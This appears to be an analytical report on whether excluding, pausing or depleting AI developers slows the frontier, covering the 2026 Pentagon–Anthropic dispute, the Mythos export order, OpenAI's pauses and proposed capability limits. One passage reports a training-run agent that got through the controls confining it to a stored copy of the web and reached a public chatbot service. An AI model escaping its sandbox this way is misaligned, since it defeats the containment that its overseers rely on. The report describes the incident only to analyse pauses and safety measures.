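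The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That act is a law for directing industry in the national interest.

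Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already relying on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws.

### What the government prohibited

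These orders differed greatly in reach, and only the narrower of the two announced bans on contractors survives.

| Order | Whom it covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | Ruled unlawful retaliation in August |
| Hegseth's ban on commerce | All military contractors, in all their business | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Struck down in August |
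| Designation under section 4713 | Suppliers of information technology to the Pentagon | Upheld in September |

Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. It is broader than section 3252 because it also covers goods and services that include some information technology, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on military work. Those contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

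Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military and supplied Anthropic with chips or cloud computing, so an enforceable ban would have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic. The government retreated from the ban in court, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* concludes that it had no legal effect.

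### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It sued over the other measures in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo, on the grounds that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it. Lin also noted that on March 4, a day after the designation, the official who had written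 the memo told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the main disagreement was over Section 4713, which defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, such as sabotage by a foreign power. The majority held that the definition concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On her reading, the majority's definition covers any supplier willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

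CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the ruling a troubling precedent. A simpler explanation for the different results is that section 3252 concerns risks from an "adversary", a word Congress did not use in section 4713, and that the appeals judges gave the Pentagon more deference on national security than Lin did.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon's ban remains in force.

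### Who took the military work

Competitors quickly replaced Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and xAI made a deal to put its Grok chatbot on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI) and the startup Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

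DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the agreements allow "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI maintained that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. The exclusion moved the work to other developers without reducing the military's use of AI, on terms that most of those developers had already accepted for unclassified systems.

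Some civilian work moved too. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them, though this doesn't show that they left. Lin's March order let civilian agencies return to Claude, and several, including NASA, tested Anthropic's new Mythos model in the spring. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also tested it, according to press reports.

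### What happened to Anthropic's revenue and compute

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and most of the restrictions were suspended within a month, so nobody can check it against what happened.

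The military contract was small, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The contract was therefore worth at most a third of one percent of its sales. Revenue was growing so fast that even a loss of several billion dollars would not have been visible in the total.

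The dispute may also have won Anthropic customers. The D.C. Circuit cited press reports of new business deals and Amodei's remark to staff that Claude had risen to second place in the app store. The court used this evidence only to argue that the harm was limited, and any such gain can't be separated from the industry-wide growth in demand for better models.

Suppliers kept serving Anthropic, and its compute grew. In April the company announced agreements with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027, and with Amazon for up to five gigawatts. Google and Amazon both signed agreements with the Pentagon within weeks. The designation took away a customer, but it did not bar the two cloud companies from selling compute to Anthropic or bar Anthropic from hiring anyone.

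Losing customers can still reduce a developer's compute later, because revenue pays for chips and lenders consider it before financing data centers. If Anthropic had lost $3 billion a year in revenue and would have spent half of it on compute, its annual compute budget would have been $1.5 billion smaller. In a year when every available chip had a buyer, another company would have bought that compute.

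### The licence requirement for Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department's measure came closer to halting a developer's work. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, anywhere in the world, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States.

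Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with a rule aimed at foreign users (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

The order's legal basis was disputed. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the ban to nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled. Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

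On June 26 the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had put safeguards in place and had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

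For those 18 days, OpenAI and Google had the market for the strongest models largely to themselves. They are the most likely to have gained, since the order covered no other company's models, but there are no public figures on how many customers switched. Some customers probably used older Claude models, which remained available. Businesses also had a new reason to keep a second supplier, having seen how easily the government could switch off a model.

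The effect on research is easier to put an upper limit on. The order could have denied employees on work visas access to the company's best models, which they may have needed to study and to help write code. Permanent residents were exempt under the usual definition of a foreign person. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped for 18 days and then resumed at its old pace, its next model would have arrived about 18 days late. The actual delay was probably shorter, because some of the chips that had been serving Fable and Mythos were free for training during that time.

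Relations with the government remained mixed. In early September, Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side", but a day later the Pentagon's Emil Michael replied that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Where Anthropic's models stood afterwards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, eight months after the designation. According to Epoch AI's brief of November 11, the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither measure pushed Anthropic out of the leading group, but Anthropic had lost no compute, so it had little reason to fall behind.

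The scores also help to estimate what removing Anthropic altogether would have done to the frontier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is worth

12 · 5/14 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at the earlier rate. But on November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had disappeared in the spring and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, the best public model would have reached that level about a week later than it did. The apparent lead of four months came from comparing a new model with a competitor's older one.

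This estimate leaves out private models, where Anthropic may have had a longer lead. It also leaves out the effect of competition, since OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 Astra later if it had no rival. Still, when two developers are this close, shutting one down barely changes what the best available AI can do, even before anyone takes over its chips.

### Data center capacity that changed hands

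In a shortage, the predicted relocation share is close to 100 percent. Neither measure against Anthropic tested this prediction. In several other cases, however, a US company gave up data center capacity it had contracted for or planned to use. A buyer's withdrawal frees capacity for other buyers just as a government exclusion would.

In March 2025, Semafor reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional computing from CoreWeave. OpenAI signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave for up to $11.9 billion the same month. All of the computing appears to have moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, but Microsoft had been buying much of its capacity to serve OpenAI, so some of the chips may be running the same work under a different contract.

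Also in March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of data center projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They found that Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States. They did not establish how much of the two gigawatts other companies took over, and part of it was only planned.

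The third case involved OpenAI itself. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion of their site in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the space. Within weeks the site's developer, Crusoe, announced that it would build 900 megawatts there for Microsoft, which had been giving up leases a year earlier.

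In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's Memphis data center. Anthropic said this would give it more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. SpaceX, which owned the data center by then, had signed its Pentagon agreement only days earlier. A military contractor was therefore renting one of the country's largest AI clusters to Anthropic while one arm of the government was treating Anthropic as a security risk.

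In every case another large company took at least part of the capacity, usually within weeks, which supports the prediction. The sample is biased, though, because a data center that finds a famous new tenant is more likely to make the news than one that stands empty. The companies also left by choice, so they could time their exit or give the owner time to find a replacement. A government order taking effect overnight might idle machines for longer.

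The cases differ in their effect on the frontier. The transfer of Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic probably brought the frontier forward, because it moved compute from a company behind the leaders to one of the leaders. The two transfers to Microsoft and Meta gave capacity to companies whose own models were further back, although Microsoft also rents compute to leading developers.

An order that cut Anthropic off from its suppliers would have moved compute from a leading developer to its competitors. Much of that compute would have been easy to reuse. Anthropic trains partly on chips that Google designs, and Google could have used those to train Gemini without changing its software. Amazon's chips would have taken longer to put back into use because fewer developers had adapted their code to them, and until then the order would have slowed AI development as well as moved it elsewhere.

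## Developers that pause on their own

A developer can also choose to stop work. Unlike an excluded buyer, it keeps its chips and researchers, so competitors do not get them. But competitors keep working, and one of them may soon pull ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its reason for withdrawing a promise to pause. OpenAI still stopped some of its most advanced work twice later that year, and in November it proposed limits for all developers.

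### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company listed the safeguards its models would need at each level of capability and promised to pause development and release if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

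Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes the promise to pause. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

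The argument against pausing alone is that the frontier keeps moving as long as any strong developer keeps working, and the developer that takes over may be less careful than the one that stopped. Neither claim holds if a careful leader pauses for less time than its lead, because it is still ahead when it resumes.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, which its policy defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having such a model. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that case, and Anthropic would delay until it could too.

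The promise about a lead applies only while a pause by one developer would slow the frontier. In November 2026, a pause would have slowed it only a little, because OpenAI's best public model was about a week behind Anthropic's.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund think the old promise was weaker than most people believed. The second version of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

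Williams and Freund also see a benefit in Anthropic's policy change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. They prefer open reasoning about risk to a promise that the company would probably not have kept.

They mainly worry that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have moved others to act. The frontier formula leaves out this effect because it treats every competitor's pace as fixed. If one developer's pause led a government or its competitors to slow down too, the frontier could fall back by more than the developer's lead.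 A developer that reports an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to prompt others to slow down.

Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he proposed principles for legislation.

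Others doubt that Anthropic means it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped promise. By November 24 more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

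The accusation of racing exposes a weakness in the replacement argument, which is that each leading developer can cite the others as the reason it must continue. Anthropic is one of the competitors that OpenAI and Google can cite. They can all be right that pausing alone would achieve little, even though a joint pause would achieve a lot.

### A three-month pause by a leader two months ahead

How much a lone pause achieves depends partly on how fast the developer progresses afterward. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models. In one, the developer quickly returns to an underlying trend and ends up where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause.

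Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of the second and pauses for three months. If capability is measured in months of progress, the second developer is at 0 when the pause begins and the leader is at 2. Each normally gains one unit a month, so without a pause the frontier would be at t + 2 after t months. With the pause, the leader stays at 2 and the second developer catches up after two months.

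If the leader resumes at its old rate, its level from the third month on is

2 + (t − 3) = t − 1

The second developer is at t, so it leads by one month from then on. The frontier stays two months behind where it would have been. The third month of the pause does not slow the frontier and only causes the leader to lose first place.

If the leader returns to its trend, it has to work faster than usual for a while. At twice the usual speed its level is

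2 + 2(t − 3) = 2t − 4

The developer that paused catches up with the second developer in month 4 and returns to its old trend in month 6. In those two months, the frontier makes four months' worth of progress.

| Months since the pause began | Frontier without a pause | Frontier if the leader loses the whole pause | Frontier if the leader returns to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
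| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

Both models give the same frontier for the first four months, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the strongest models during the pause itself. More generally, if the lead is L, the pause lasts P, and the leader eventually makes up a share k of it, the lasting delay to the frontier is

min{L, (1 − k) · P}

In this example, the leader stays first only if it recovers more than a third of the time it lost by pausing. If it recovers half, the frontier is delayed by 1.5 months and the leader is still half a month ahead.

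AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models but does not estimate where. A pause in training need not stop data center construction or chip deliveries, so the developer can resume with as much compute as it would have had anyway, which helps it catch up. But a very large training run goes better if the developer has learned from a somewhat smaller one first, and a paused developer misses some of that learning. It also misses some of the faster research, revenue and new staff that better models bring, all of which help a developer make further progress.

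The effect of a pause also depends on what the developer stops doing. A developer that keeps training and only withholds its models from customers still learns most of what it needs for the next one, so its pause would delay the best public models but hardly affect the best private ones. A developer that instead stops training but keeps selling its existing products still earns revenue.

The example also assumes that the second developer keeps the same pace. That developer might slow down if it had been learning from the leader's models, or speed up if it gained the leader's customers.

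### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its two main reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

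OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback on the results. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and tests continued. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

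The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the controls meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). OpenAI later said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

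The incident shows a limit of the replacement argument. Anthropic's continued work could make up for OpenAI's lost progress, but it could not cause an agent to escape from OpenAI's systems during those 11 days. Some risks come from a developer's own models, and pausing reduces them whatever competitors do.

Competitors did not pause with OpenAI in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A few weeks later, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk welcomed the call. The OpenAI pause may have influenced him, but the first reason he gives is AI's rapid progress since the summer.

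Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The public record shows little sign of one:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the first pause; Astra is not yet released |
| September 17 | Karpf describes Anthropic as winning the race |
| September 20 – October 1 | Second pause |
| By early November | GPT-6 Astra holds the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 169 |
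| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174 |
| November 17 | Epoch AI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties Fable 5.2 |

Within seven weeks of resuming work, OpenAI was therefore at or near the top of the index, both before and after Fable 5.2 came out. It had either lost very little ground or caught up quickly.

The pauses were too short to show which. At the index's earlier rate of 14 points a year, the two pauses together, 25 days at most, are worth

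14 · 25/365 ≈ 1 point

of progress, even if OpenAI had stopped everything. Successive record holders have differed by five points, and a company can easily move a release by a few weeks for commercial reasons. Nobody knows when OpenAI would have released either Astra model without the pauses. Their main effect may also fall on later models, such as the one that the postponed training run was meant to improve. In figures that OpenAI published in November, there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)).

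The safeguards that OpenAI added may slow it more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes up compute equal to about 20 percent of the model use it covers. If it covered everything and OpenAI had no extra chips, 1/1.2 of its compute would be left for other work. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is a lasting delay of

12 · log(1.2) / log(10) ≈ 1 month

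The actual delay is smaller because much of OpenAI's compute needs no such monitoring. But a competitor without these safeguards avoids the delay entirely, so the replacement argument applies to ordinary safety spending as well as to pauses.

### Limits for every developer

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They argued that without such an agreement, cautious companies would fall behind. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in February but reached a different conclusion.

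A shared limit needs a measure that works for all developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p(xᵢ) to the i-th piece of a text before seeing it, its average loss over N pieces is

ℓ = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

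and its perplexity is e^ℓ. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations. Lower is better, so a limit would be a perplexity below which no developer could go until it met the agreed safety conditions. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of its progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to mitigate. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write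 code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August.

OpenAI's own history supports this objection. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that by these figures, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Until GPT-5.3, a cap set in 2023 at GPT-4's perplexity would have done little to stop OpenAI from improving its models. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces during that time, which affects the score. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies for the same reason.

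Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading developers, a one-year cap would delay the frontier by about six months, with a range of three to eight. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over fully, partly because developers under a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover, which could shorten the delay.

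This is leakage inside one company, since the developer replaces the pretraining progress it isn't allowed to make with progress in reinforcement learning. A limit based on several measures, including tests of what finished models can do, would leave less room for this substitution. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity.

### Developers that do not sign

If all the leading developers kept to a limit, none would lose its place to another. Developers outside the agreement could still advance, so the frontier would stay at the limit only until the strongest of them reached it and began to set the pace. An agreement therefore delays the frontier by at most its members' lead over the strongest non-member. That lead grows as more of the strongest developers join.

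| Who stops at the limit | Strongest developer outside | Time before it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI alone | The other one | About a week, judging by public models in November 2026 |
| All leading US developers | Probably Moonshot, in China | 3 months on a general index, 8–10 months on secret benchmarks |
| Every developer able to reach the limit | None | As long as the limit lasts |

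The times given for Moonshot are based on the measured lag of open-weight models. They may be too short, because Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the answers of US models. Doing so could help an outsider reach the limit but would hardly help it go further. A Chinese outsider would also still be short of chips, since the signatories would keep theirs for reinforcement learning and for serving customers.

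An agreement to pause makes it more attractive to stay outside. A company that did not sign could offer customers the strongest model on the market and attract researchers who wanted to build one. This induced entry would most likely come from a wealthy company that already has large clusters and is not far behind. If Google stayed out, for example, an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would probably achieve little.

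Companies that signed the agreement but secretly broke the limit would have the same effect as companies that never signed. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. People outside a company can test its released model, but the model's perplexity figure depends on the company's own unreleased pretraining data and methods. Without inspectors, each company would have to trust its competitors' figures.

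Laws could bind domestic companies that refuse to sign a voluntary limit, which is one reason for the legislation Amodei wants. But they would not bind developers abroad. OpenAI says it will build voluntary standards with other developers now and advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Until such rules exist, signatories would have to choose between being overtaken and giving up the limit.

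Under its own commitments, Anthropic will delay to match its competitors' safeguards only if every developer that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. One careless developer near the frontier would release Anthropic from that commitment and end any joint limit built on similar promises.

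## Withdrawing researchers

Campaigners have urged researchers to resign from the leading AI developers or turn down their job offers, hoping that the companies cannot build stronger models without them. But researchers who leave usually go on working elsewhere, and one of the two leading developers was founded by a group of researchers who left the other.

### Where researchers go

A developer can lose researchers because candidates refuse to join, or because employees leave the field, move to a competitor or start their own companies. Only refusing to join and leaving the field can reduce the number of people working on advanced AI.

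| What the researcher does | People working on advanced AI | Effect on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to join | One fewer, unless a replacement comes from outside the field | None, unless the researcher joins one |
| Leaves the field | One fewer, unless a replacement comes from outside the field | None |
| Moves to a competitor | Unchanged | They gain a researcher and some of the old employer's know-how |
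| Founds a new developer | Unchanged at first, then more if the company recruits outsiders | They face a new competitor |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Most researchers who quit a leading developer are much younger and have decades of work ahead.

Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI lost some of the people who had built its GPT-3 model but still released ChatGPT less than two years later, and Anthropic became a second developer at the frontier.

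This is a case of induced entry, since the company would not exist if its founders had stayed at OpenAI. Their departure probably sped up AI as a whole. They would have worked on similar models at OpenAI, but their company also attracted investors, chips and recruits, and gave OpenAI a close competitor.

Later departures had a similar result. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Investors will fund well-known researchers before they have a product, so a senior employee who resigns can become a competitor within months.

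### The threat to move OpenAI to Microsoft

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of compute, said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

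The letter also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But destroying it would have removed little from the field. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could have continued at Microsoft with much of the same code on the same chips. The relocation share would have been close to 100 percent, with some weeks or months of disruption.

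Researchers who threaten to leave therefore have more power over their employer than over the pace of AI. An employer has to take the threat seriously when its staff have good offers elsewhere, but those offers also mean that the work will continue there.

### The hiring contest since 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI developers by hiring. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new research group. Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Matt Deitke, a researcher, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta. In July, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had tried to buy, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers.

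Most of this money went to recruiting people who were already working on AI. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, which freed those people to work for others. Meta's hiring also did not change who was ahead. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places on Epoch AI's capability index.

Researchers also choose employers for reasons other than pay. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Some of those who left probably preferred Anthropic's stance on safety. If so, concern about AI risk moved staff to another frontier company, the opposite of what campaigners for withdrawal want.

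High pay eventually increases the supply of researchers by drawing people from physics, mathematics and other parts of computing. But a doctorate takes about five years, roughly as long as building a chip factory. So the supply of experienced researchers, like the supply of chips, should be inelastic at first and much more elastic later.

### Does refusing a job change anything?

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with a familiar excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) used it to defend taking a well-paid job in a harmful industry to give the money away. The same reasoning implies that refusing such a job does little good, because the employer hires the next candidate and loses only the difference in quality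 between the two.

Suppose Alice would produce 100 units of useful research a year at the leading developer. She refuses to work there, and the company hires Ben, who produces 95. If Ben leaves the second developer to take the job, that company also has a vacancy, and the chain of vacancies continues until someone from outside the field fills one.

| Employer | Would have had | Hires instead | Loss |
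|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Alice (100) | Ben (95) | 5 |
| Second developer | Ben (95) | Chloe (85) | 10 |
| Start-up | Chloe (85) | Dan (60), from finance | 25 |
| All three together | | | 40 |

When Alice turns down the leader, the leader loses 5 units and the field as a whole loses 40, the difference between Alice and Dan. The companies behind the leader bear the other 35, so if the aim is to slow the frontier, the leader's 5 units matter most.

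The argument assumes that the employer fills every job. But leading developers often have a minimum standard and would hire anyone who meets it. If such a company finds no replacement for Alice, it loses all 100 units. If there is a 30 percent chance of that, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5 units, almost seven times the original estimate. In a 2015 article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin made a similar point and partly withdrew the charity's earlier emphasis on replaceability.

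The effect of each refusal also depends on how many people refuse. Suppose a developer hires its 100 best candidates, the best produces 100 units, and each of the others produces 0.2 less than the one before. An average hire then produces about 90 units and the first candidate on the waiting list 80, so if one average candidate refuses, the developer loses about 10 units. If 50 average candidates refuse, the developer has to hire down to number 150 on its list and loses about 15 units per refusal. A campaign therefore has to account for the lower output of candidates further down the list, which someone deciding alone can ignore.

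The best researchers may also be so much better than others that nobody comparable is available to replace them. Pay of $250 million suggests that some employers believe this, although they may also be paying to keep a researcher away from a competitor.

Another objection is that if people worried about safety refuse to work for a developer and less worried people replace them, the developer may lose much of its caution but little speed. This argument favours staying, and Anthropic used a version of it when it dropped its promise to pause. It is convincing only if cautious employees change what their employer does.

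A protest by Google employees in 2018 changed the company's conduct for several years but did not stop the programme they opposed. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire the next year, but the programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2026 Google signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

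### Evidence from other sciences

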